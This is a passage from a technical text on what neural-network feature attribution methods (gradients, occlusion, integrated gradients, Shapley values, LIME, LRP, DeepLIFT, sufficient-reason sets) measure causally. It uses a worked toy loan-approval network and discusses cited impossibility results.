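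The approximation assumes a smooth network, but a ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at sharp edges. Its second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, which leaves only f(μ), the output for the average applicant. Suppose 60% of applicants have a high income and, independently, 60% have a clean record. Without guarantors, the network would approve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them. But the average applicant has x2 = x3 = 0.6, which makes h = 0.2, so the formula gives 20%. The published accuracy check compares the fast version of the second-order term with the exact version, so it would not reveal this kind of error.

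Most of the tests compared the scores with what was already known. In a ReLU network that classifies irises, the scores for petal width agreed with a decision tree trained on the same flowers. In a network that predicts flight paths, the scores for an abnormal landing matched the flight recorder report. A test on artificial sequences is more informative because it includes an intervention. The first three entries of each sequence are all close to 1 or all close to −1, depending on the class, and the rest are noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each of these three entries with noise and counted how many of a million predictions changed.

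| Entry | Average causal effect | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The network had learned to ignore the third entry, which the average causal effect reflects but integrated gradients does not. However, the average causal effect is highest for the second entry, which changed only nine predictions. This is not strictly an error, because the average causal effect measures the shift in the average output, not the number of changed labels. But it would mislead anyone who used the scores to find which entry decides the label most often.

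### Estimating effects from recorded runs

Khademi and Honavar (2020) object in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* that the 2019 method works only for neural networks and requires access to their structure and weights. This is a fair criticism of the approximation, which uses derivatives. It applies less to the average causal effect itself, which anyone who can run the network can estimate.

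Their alternative treats recorded inputs and outputs like data from an observational medical study, with one feature as the treatment. They try six estimators, which use methods such as regression, boosted decision trees or numerical optimisation to weight the records so that this feature is no longer related to the others. Each estimator then measures how the output varies with the feature. The feature's score is its estimated average effect if that differs significantly from zero, and 0 otherwise, so an XOR feature would still score 0.

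Khademi and Honavar tested this on 1,000 of the artificial sequences. They found clear effects for the first three entries with all six estimators. They report no effect for the other nine, but four of the estimators gave the twelfth entry a p-value of 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold. With nine irrelevant entries, the chance of at least one such false positive is about 37% if the tests are independent.

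The result for the third entry is more worrying. Khademi and Honavar say they took their network from the 2019 experiments. If it is the same network, replacing the third entry with noise changed none of a million predictions, yet all six estimators give that entry a large effect. This is probably because the first three entries always agree in the data. No record has a third entry that differs from the other two, so weighting the records cannot show what the network does in that case.

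On real data, the estimators sometimes contradict one another. For a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease, the six estimates of the effect of the patient's age lie between 15.2 and 16.8, but those for one measure of pitch variation in the voice range from about −4,800 to +23,800. Khademi and Honavar advise trusting a score only when the estimators largely agree, but the estimators also agreed about the third entry. The method already assumes that the user can query the model, so changing the feature and running the model again would be safer.

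### Shares of the output's variance

Measuring variance instead of signed change keeps positive and negative effects from canceling out. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) does this with a score that separates a feature's own contribution from what it passes on from other features. In the paper's analogy, a relay runner who receives the baton late and then loses more time is responsible only for the additional delay.

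If the features are independent, there is no effect to pass from one feature to another, and each score is a share of the output's variance. Let V(I) be the fraction of the variance removed by knowing the features in the set I. A feature's score is the rise in V when it joins the set, averaged over all orders in which the features can join. In the XOR network with fair, independent inputs, knowing one feature removes none of the variance and knowing both removes all of it. Each feature therefore adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its score is 1/2. In the loan network, the guarantor scores 31/45, or about 0.69, while income and record score 7/45 each.

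These shares have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature helps or harms an applicant. The evidence for them on real data is also thin. With no true attributions to compare against, Saha and colleagues set the features that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured how much the output changed. Their scores did about 7% better than the best competitor on car fuel consumption and about 6% better on criminal recidivism, and they tied with most methods on artificial data. Setting features to zero has the weaknesses described earlier. Two versions of their score also rank different features first in the recidivism data.

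### Minimal sufficient sets

A set of feature values from one run is sufficient if it fixes the output whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets for run A are {x1} and {x2, x3}, the two sufficient grounds for approval from the previous section.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) calls these sets PI-explanations, and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls them sufficient reasons. These sets combine the two standards: their values must be those of the run being explained, but the guarantee covers every configuration that contains them. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) likewise describes the guarantee as a global property of the classifier, and the explanation as local because its values also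 hold for the actual input.

| Run | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Values in every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,1,1) | Approved | {x1} and {x2, x3} | None |
| B (1,0,0) | Approved | {x1} | Guarantor |
| C (0,1,1) | Approved | {x2, x3} | High income, clean record |
| D (0,0,1) | Refused | {x1, x2} | No guarantor, low income |

Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a value belongs to every minimal sufficient set, changing it alone reverses the decision. The last column therefore lists the but-for causes, and it is correctly empty for run A.

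Overturning A's approval requires changing at least one feature in each sufficient set. The smallest sets of features that can do this are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which are the actual causes of the approval under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls such sets necessary reasons. Beckers proves a related result for models that contain only inputs and an output: if the inputs do not cause one another, a value is an actual cause under his definition exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Both loan networks from the previous section have the same sufficient sets, so we cannot tell from these sets that a guarantor switches off the credit assessment in one of the networks.

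One run can also be enough to prove that a feature is a total cause. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes a college applicant, Robin, whose admission has five sufficient reasons, three of which mention a rich hometown. The other two do not, so the hometown did not decide Robin's admission, but it must decide the outcome for some other applicant. If a value belongs to a minimal sufficient set, leaving it out breaks the guarantee, so the output differs in some configuration that keeps the rest of the set. Restoring the value there restores the output. In the same way, run A shows that income is a total cause because income belongs to {x2, x3}, although it made no difference to A. A feature missing from a run's minimal sufficient sets can still be a total cause, so run B, whose only set is {x1}, does not show that income never matters.

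To find one minimal set, *Slice and Explain* (2026) starts with all the feature values and tries dropping them one at a time, keeping a value only if the guarantee fails without it. The order determines which set it finds. In run A, dropping the guarantor first leads to {x2, x3}, and dropping income first leads to {x1}. Finding all the minimal sets is harder, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Some methods give a weaker guarantee. *FAME* (2026) computes sets that fix the output only for inputs within a certain distance of the actual one. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, require only that the output stay the same when all the other features take a single baseline value. If that value is 0, the output for D is still a refusal even when none of D's feature values are kept, because the network also refuses (0,0,0).

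These sets do not rank the features within them. Shapley scores provide a ranking, but it can conflict with the sets, as the next section shows.

### Too many configurations to check

Twenty yes-or-no features have 2^20 configurations, about a million, and a computer can run through them all. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has too many to run through, a number with 237 digits. Features with more than two values increase the count further, and one such as income in dollars can take thousands.

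Some algorithms can settle many configurations at once. The algorithm in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* calculates upper and lower bounds on the output for a whole group of inputs. For example, if the guarantor is fixed at 1, income is fixed at 0, and the record can be anything from 0 to 1, then h is 0, s is 1 and the output is 1, so one calculation covers both values of the record. If income is left open too, the bounds on the output are 0 and 2, which is inconclusive, so the algorithm splits the group and repeats the calculation. It found every minimal actual cause in models of up to 28 yes-or-no variables, within three minutes per case. At 30 variables, it finished about two thirds of the cases.

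The other option is to sample. Draw settings of the other features at random, change the feature of interest in each, and use the share of cases in which the output changes as an estimate of its influence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of draws m that keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.005, or 738 draws. Each draw takes two runs of the network. The formula does not include the number of features, so 738 draws are enough whether the input is a loan form or an image. Estimating the average change to the same precision takes four times as many draws, because the change can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the 95% confidence has to hold for twenty features at once, each influence needs 1,337 draws.

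A sample of this size can estimate how often a feature matters but cannot establish that it never matters. Suppose a network approves an applicant only if all twenty of its features are 1. Each feature then affects the output in only one of the 524,288 settings of the other nineteen. The probability that 738 draws include that setting is about 0.14%, so the estimate will almost certainly be 0. That is well within the error bound of 0.05, but an auditor who concluded that the feature is not a total cause would be wrong. A 95% chance of drawing that setting requires about 1.6 million draws, three times the number of settings.

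This also happens in trained networks. The second entry of the artificial sequences changed nine predictions in a million, and 738 draws would detect such a change less than 1% of the time. If 738 draws show no change, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the feature decides at most about 0.4% of cases. For a bank with a million applicants a year, that could be 4,000 people.

### Which configurations should count

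How often a feature matters also depends on the weight given to each configuration. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) always measures influence under a stated probability distribution over inputs. A simple choice is to make each feature 1 with probability p, independently of the others. In the loan network, the guarantor matters unless income and record are both good, so its influence is 1 − p². Income matters only when there is no guarantor and the record is good, so its influence is p(1 − p). The record has the same influence by symmetry.

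| Weighting | Guarantor | High income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All configurations equal (p = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Most applicants weak (p = 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Most applicants strong (p = 0.9) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average over all p from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Other features as in the bank's pool | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every row uses the same network. According to *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025), averaging over all p gives the Shapley value when the function is increasing, so the Shapley value also weights configurations in a particular way. The last row draws the other features from the bank's pool. Nobody in that pool has a high income without a guarantor, so the clean record scores 0 even though it is a total cause.

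Equal weights stay the same when the applicants change, but they count an implausible applicant, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage, as much as a typical one. Weights taken from the data describe the effect on people who actually apply, but they go out of date as the applicant pool shifts. The score for the clean record, for example, would rise if the bank attracted high earners without guarantors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues combine the two approaches in their baseline, weighting all values of the chosen feature equally and the other features according to the data.

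Minimal sufficient sets raise the same issue, because someone has to decide in which configurations the set must guarantee the output. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) leaves out configurations that cannot occur, which makes the explanations shorter. If every high-income applicant in the bank's pool had a guarantor, high income alone would be sufficient for A's approval. That explanation would help predict the network's decisions about this pool, but it would attribute the guarantor's effect to income.

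The weights on input configurations don't affect whether a feature ever matters. For measuring how often it matters, weights from the data are usually more useful, as long as the auditor publishes them with the score. However, they can hide harm to a small group. If a network uses sex only in decisions about applicants over seventy, who make up 1% of the total, the influence of sex is at most 0.01 overall but could be as high as 1 within that group. An auditor should therefore calculate a feature's influence separately for any group that the network might treat differently.

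## What each attribution method measures

This section explains what the common attribution methods compute and which causal question, if any, each score can be used to answer. In the formulas, f is the network's output, x is the run's input and b is the baseline. For the loan network, the baseline is all zeros, meaning no guarantor, low income and a poor record. The worked example is run A, with input (1,1,1), in which the guarantor alone was enough for approval, and so were high income and a good record together.

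### Slopes at the actual input

The **gradient** score of feature i is the slope

∂f/∂x_i, calculated at x.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one feature by a tiny amount while leaving the others at their actual values. For applicant E, who has an income of $40,000, a clean record and no guarantor, the slope for income is 1, so each extra $1,000 raises the output by 0.01. That is a true causal statement about the network, but an extra $1,000 would not turn E's refusal into an approval.

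In run A all three slopes are 0 because s is 2, and no tiny change brings it below the cap of 1, so the output stays at 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is 0 because it is flat there.

In runs B and C, s is exactly 1, where the output has a corner and so no single slope. Software usually sets ReLU's slope at 0 to 0. With that convention, the missing guarantor in run C gets a score of 1, even though adding a guarantor would not change the output.

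**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what an attribution measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, illustrates this with two investments, x1 and x2, that grow to a total of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 in ten years. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an investor deciding where to put the next dollar would be right to rank the second investment higher. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, and the first investment correctly ranks higher as a source of the total.

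Outside linear models, the product only estimates the effect of removing the feature, assuming that the slope stays constant as the feature goes to zero. For E's clean record, the estimate is 1 × 1 = 1, but removing the record would lower E's output by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.

### Replacing one feature

**Occlusion** performs the intervention instead of estimating it:

f(x) − f(x with feature i set to b_i).

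The score is the exact effect of replacing the feature's actual value with b_i in one run. If it is not zero, the replacement changed the output, so the feature is a but-for cause of the original output. All three scores are 0 in run A.

Occlusion requires running the network once for each feature, which can take hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues. The result also depends on how much is covered at once. When they slid grey squares of different sizes over one photograph, the main subject stood out in the attribution map only with the larger squares. Covering a few pixels of a dog may leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise.

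### Averaging over a path or an order

**Integrated gradients** avoids the flat region by averaging slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

(x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

For run A, the line consists of the points (α, α, α). The guarantor's slope is 1 until the output reaches the cap. The slopes for income and record are 0 until α passes 1/2, when h becomes positive, and then 1 until the output reaches the cap. Once h is positive, s = α + (2α − 1), which reaches the cap of 1 at α = 2/3. The guarantor therefore scores 2/3, and income and record score 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 each.

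The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. This total is the effect of a real intervention that changes every feature from its baseline value to its actual value. The individual scores can't be interpreted this way, because each averages the effects of tiny changes to applicants who could not exist, such as one with 0.3 guarantors.

**Shapley values with a fixed baseline** move from b to x one whole feature at a time and average over every order:

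Σ [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] · [f(S and i actual) − f(S actual)],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, k is the size of S, and every feature not listed as actual has its baseline value. Run A has six orders. In four of them the guarantor arrives before income and record are both in place, and raises the output from 0 to 1. In the other two, income and record come first, and whichever of them comes second gets the credit. The scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

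Integrated gradients and the Shapley method can give different attributions for the same function, baseline and input. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x1, while the Shapley method attributes half to each feature. They call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". But there is a reason to prefer the Shapley result for causal claims. Setting x2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so x2 is a but-for cause, yet integrated gradients attributes nothing to it because x2 is larger than x1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

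Sundararajan and colleagues also object to the Shapley method on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so evaluating a single order of features takes about 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The Shapley method's mixtures of input and baseline may also be unlike anything in the training data.

Each term in the Shapley formula is the effect of a real intervention in some configuration, so a feature with a non-zero score must be a total cause, provided the mixed configurations count as possible inputs. A feature with a score of zero may still be a cause, because the terms can cancel. In the XOR example, when both boxes on the form are ticked, the network doesn't flag it and both Shapley scores are 0. Occlusion correctly gives each box a score of −1, because unticking either one would produce a flag.

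### Fitting a line and passing relevance back

**LIME** switches features on and off at random, runs the network on each result, and fits a linear model. If z_i is 1 when feature i keeps its actual value and 0 when it takes the baseline value, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w_0 − Σ w_i z_i)² + λ Σ w_i².

The function π makes samples close to x count more, and the last term keeps the weights small. The weight w_i is feature i's score. For numerical features, some versions add random noise instead of switching features off.

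Suppose each feature stays on with probability p, independently of the others, and λ is 0. Then w_i equals the average change in the output when feature i is switched on. For run A, the scores are 1 − p² for the guarantor and p(1 − p) for income and record. At p = 1/2 they are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the influences from the previous section. At p = 0.9 they are 0.19, 0.09 and 0.09, and as p approaches 1 they all approach 0, the score that occlusion gives each feature. Changing p, a setting that users may never look at, can therefore move the scores most of the way from the influences to the occlusion scores.

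**Layer-wise relevance propagation** changes nothing in the input. It starts with the output as the amount of "relevance" to share out and works backwards. Under the most common rule, each unit j passes its relevance r_j to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

r_i = Σ r_j · z_ij / (Σ z_kj + c_j + ε), summed over the units j that i feeds.

Here z_ij is unit i's value times the weight of its connection to j, the inner sum runs over every unit that feeds j, c_j is j's constant, and ε is a small number with the same sign as the rest of the denominator, which prevents division by zero. In run A the output is 1, to which s contributes 2 and the cap unit t contributes −1, so s receives 2 and t receives −1. The sum inside t is 2 − 1 = 1, so t passes 2 × (−1) = −2 back to s. This leaves s and the three features with 0, and the whole output is attributed to the constant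 inside t.

Nobody would call that constant the reason for A's approval, but the arithmetic does have an indirect causal interpretation. Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. With functions that are not 0 at 0, such as the sigmoid, they found that the method failed and concentrated its scores on a few features.

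DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline and uses the average slope between the two. Both ReLU units in the loan network then have a slope of 1/2 instead of 1 or 0, and the scores for run A are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

### The scores for run A

| Method or standard | Guarantor | High income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
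| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| DeepLIFT | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| LIME, p = 1/2 and λ = 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Single-run: but-for cause? | No | No | No |
| Single-run: part of an actual cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All-configuration: total cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
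| All-configuration: influence | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The zeros are correct if the question is which single change would have made A lose the loan, but they are wrong as a list of either actual or total causes. The other four rows have non-zero scores in the right places, but run A is a favourable case because every feature differs from the baseline. In run B, income equals its baseline value, so Shapley values and integrated gradients give it 0, even though income is a total cause.

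Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain why methods with such different formulas are related. They split the output into independent effects, which one feature has by itself, and interaction effects, which need several features together. Each method is then a rule for sharing these effects out. On yes-or-no inputs the loan network computes

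f = x1 + x2·x3 − x1·x2·x3.

In run A, the guarantor has an independent effect of 1, and income and record have a joint effect of 1. All three together have a joint effect of −1, because meeting both grounds for approval counts no more than meeting one. The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the features involved, so the guarantor gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and income gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Occlusion gives each feature the full value of every effect it is part of, so the guarantor and income each get 1 − 1 = 0.

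Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method must allocate each interaction effect exactly once. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT meet this criterion, but occlusion counts the same effect several times. The criterion is sound for dividing a total among inputs but is a poor test of a causal claim, because when an effect requires two inputs, removing either one removes the whole joint effect.

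### Behaviour between valid inputs

The loan network's inputs are all 0 or 1, but integrated gradients runs it on fractions. Replace the inner unit by

h := ReLU(2·x2 + 2·x3 − 3).

The value of h is still 1 when income and record are both good and 0 otherwise, so all eight decisions are unchanged. But along the line to run A, h now stays at 0 until α = 3/4. After that, it rises twice as fast as before with income and with record, and the output reaches the cap at α = 4/5. The guarantor's score rises to 0.8, and income and record each get 2 × (4/5 − 3/4) = 0.1.

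Other replacements also produce this effect. For any k of at least 1, weights of k and a constant of −(2k − 1) leave the decisions unchanged and give the guarantor a score of 2k/(2k + 1), which is 0.99 at k = 50. Training on real applications would not determine k, because every such value fits them perfectly. Part of the score therefore depends on the k that training happens to produce, which has no effect on any applicant's decision. Shapley values with a fixed baseline stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because they use only valid inputs.

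The problem is milder when the features are continuous, because halving an income gives another possible income. A photograph faded halfway to black is also a possible image, but it may be unlike any in the training data.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients partly by a requirement they call implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, fractions included, must get identical attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT violate it in general. The requirement suits the all-configuration standard, which looks only at inputs and outputs. It conflicts with the single-run standard because, as the two loan networks compared earlier showed, networks with the same decisions can have different actual causes. Those two differ on fractions, but the following two, with h as in the original network, agree everywhere:

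f := x1 + ReLU(h − x1) and f := h + ReLU(x1 − h).

Both networks compute the larger of x1 and h, and in run A the extra ReLU unit is 0 in both. With that unit held at 0, the guarantor is the only actual cause in the first network, while income and record are each an actual cause in the second.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distinguishes the two networks here, with scores of (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), but only because x1 and h are exactly equal. Whenever one is larger than the other, it does not distinguish them.

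### Sensitivity-n

Users often add scores, for example to say that two features together account for most of a decision. Ancona and colleagues give a condition for this, called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores sum to the drop in the output when all n features are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which is Sensitivity-n for the set of all features.

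No list of scores can satisfy the condition for every n in run A. Removing any one feature does not change the output, so each score would have to be 0. Removing guarantor and income together lowers the output by 1, so those two scores would have to add up to 1. Integrated gradients meets neither requirement, since it gives guarantor 2/3 instead of 0 and the pair a total of 5/6 instead of 1.

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and occlusion, all with a zero baseline, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five give the same scores, w_i·x_i, where w_i is the feature's weight. A method that assigns one score per feature cannot satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n when features interact.

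One study tested how closely each method's scores match the effect of removing several features together. For inputs from several image and text datasets, it removed 100 random sets of features of each size and correlated the drop in the output with the sum of the scores. Occlusion did best for very small sets and got worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for large ones. In one image of a digit, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the greater effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest had more. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly, which indicates that the network was nearly linear. An auditor can check for interactions between features with little effort by comparing several methods on the same run. If the methods disagree,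 interactions matter there, and no single list of scores will describe them all.

### The impossibility theorems

A positive SHAP or integrated gradients score for income does not, in general, mean that earning more would help a rejected applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including these two. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

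Three small models are enough to show the idea of the proof. In these models, income is the only feature that matters, the baseline is zero, and the applicant earns $60,000, or 0.6 in the loan network's units.

- In the first model, the output equals income, so it rises steadily from 0 to 0.6 and beyond.
- In the second, the output climbs to 0.7 at an income of 0.5 and then falls, passing 0.6 at the applicant's income.
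- In the third, the output starts at 0.6 for no income, sinks to 0.5 at an income of 0.5, and from there follows the first model.

Completeness requires income's score to equal f(0.6) − f(0), which is 0.6 in the first two models and 0 in the third. Although the first two models give income the same score, a $10,000 raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt in the second. The raise would have the same effect in the third model as in the first, despite the different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both.

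They state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose someone uses a score to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to a feature near x. Let specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first description, and sensitivity the chance of correctly switching to the second, each in the worst case over the possible models. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already reaches 1.

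The theorem requires that the feature be continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline lie partly outside the neighbourhood of x. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple bends elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not cover the yes-or-no loan network. It also does not apply when a user knows in advance that the output never falls as income rises, but such a user has little need of the score to learn the direction of income's effect.

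The gradient, the simplest method, is also reliable for questions about a small enough neighbourhood. More elaborate methods can fail at this task, but the gradient does not depend on a distant baseline.

The theorem's worst case might be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then used each attribution method to judge whether raising a feature's value would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. To find the correct answers, they ran the networks on 20 nearby values of the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although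 the networks were small.

Their remedy is to run the network at nearby values and look. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε within a distance δ. By their formula, n random runs never raise a false alarm and detect a real change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, by one calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time.

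*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with the proof checked in the Lean language. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The difficulty arises because many models can be equally good. If guarantor and income always go together in the training data, one network may rely on the guarantor and a retrained one on income. A ranking that is faithful to each network then changes when the bank retrains. To keep the ranking fixed, the bank would have to misdescribe one of the networks or leave the two features unordered. This matters for claims about which feature of a dataset is the important one, but it is no objection to a claim about the one network that made the decision.

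### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

SHAP usually averages over many reference cases rather than using one fixed baseline. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies the exact version for yes-or-no features. The value of a set of features S is the model's average output over all inputs that match the explained input on S. Each feature's score is the average change in this value when the feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features.

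They compare the scores with minimal sufficient sets. A feature is relevant to a run if at least one such set contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that irrelevant features should score 0 and relevant ones should not. Their example is the rule "if x1 then x2, otherwise x3". For the input (1,0,1), the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of x1 and x2. The output does not depend on x3 when x1 is 1, yet x3 scores 1/8. For the input (1,1,1), x1 is relevant but scores 0.

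The order of importance can be wrong too. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue this with a small decision tree, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. One more condition in the loan rule is enough to produce one. Suppose the bank approves applicants who have a guarantor, or who have a high income, a clean record and a steady job. An applicant without a guarantor meets the other three conditions and gets the loan. The three are the only minimal sufficient set, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. The exact scores are

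−17/64 for the missing guarantor and +15/64 for each of the other three.

By size, the irrelevant feature comes first.

The figure of −17/64 is still meaningful. Not having a guarantor lowers an applicant's chances when nothing else is known, and the guarantor decides the outcome in seven of the eight settings of the other features. The score measures something between the two standards. Its averages include all those other applicants, so it is a mistake to read it as an account of this approval.

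A fixed baseline solves the problem in this case, because a guarantor that is absent from both the input and the baseline scores 0. The problem remains in other cases. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, with input (1,0,1) and a baseline of zeros, the irrelevant x3 scores 1/2 and the relevant x2 scores 0.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply in two ways, both of which *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists as possible criticisms of its argument. The first reply is that real classifiers may not resemble tiny invented functions. This counts against any estimate of how often the problem occurs, but a single counterexample still disproves a guarantee. The second and better reply is that Shapley values have more than one definition. The critics have since taken up this reply in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), which argues that Shapley values can stay in use if the score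 is redefined.

One way to do that is to give a set of features the value 1 if it fixes the output and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score 0, and relevant features always score above 0. In the four-feature example, the missing guarantor gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. In run A, the scores are the familiar 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for one broad class of classifiers, so any score that is 0 for exactly the irrelevant features is likely to be slow to compute for that class.

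Users rarely see exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact calculation on 3,200 inputs to classifiers built from decision trees, and the software put the features in the right order for 113 inputs (3.5%). The dispute over the exact values also continues. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still treats the use of Shapley values in explainable AI as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

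### The quantity behind the claim

Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to measure its estimand. In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argued that work on interpreting networks seldom states one, so readers supply a stronger one than the evidence supports. They worked out what each family of methods implicitly estimates:

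| Family | Example | Implicit estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Saliency maps, SHAP, LIME | The output's sensitivity at one input, or a contribution relative to a chosen baseline |
| Probing | A classifier trained on hidden values | Whether a concept can be read off the hidden values |
| Circuit analysis | Overwriting hidden values | The effect of that replacement on the output |
| Decomposition | Sparse autoencoders | Factors that best reconstruct the hidden values under a constraint such as sparsity |
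| Theory-grounded methods | Distributed alignment search | Structure that is unique up to stated ambiguities, if the assumptions hold |

A saliency map gives the effect of a feature at a single input x, but the accompanying text tends to describe how the model behaves in general. To support the general claim, a researcher has to name an intervention, average its effect over a stated distribution of inputs, and check that the result holds for other baselines. Even this can fail if the average is signed, because positive and negative effects can cancel, as in the XOR network.

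Occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed baseline seem to provide more than associational evidence about a network, because they overwrite inputs and run the network again. Rerunning the network also answers the counterfactual question of what this output would have been with the changed input. Joshi and colleagues class attribution evidence as merely associational, arguing that nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data, but the same paper lists changing a prompt as an intervention. Their classification does fit claims about the world the inputs describe, such as what would happen to an applicant who actually got a raise.

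In a survey of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of neural networks, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them, which suggests that this mismatch is common. Language models did the first round of classification. Many of the verbs in the claims, such as "encodes", are ambiguous, so the half counted here are possible overstatements rather than definite errors.

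## Handling input features that cause one another

Suppose a network sets a credit card's limit from two features, monthly income and monthly spending. It raises the limit by $2 for each extra dollar of spending and gives income a weight of zero. But each extra dollar of income leads an applicant to spend, on average, an extra 50 cents. Is income a cause of the credit limit?

If someone changes only the income entry on the form and runs the network again, the limit stays the same, whatever the spending entry is. Income is therefore not a total cause of the network's output. But an applicant who gets a raise of $1,000 a month will typically spend another $500, which raises the limit by $1,000. Income is therefore a total cause in the larger system that includes both the network and the applicant's life.

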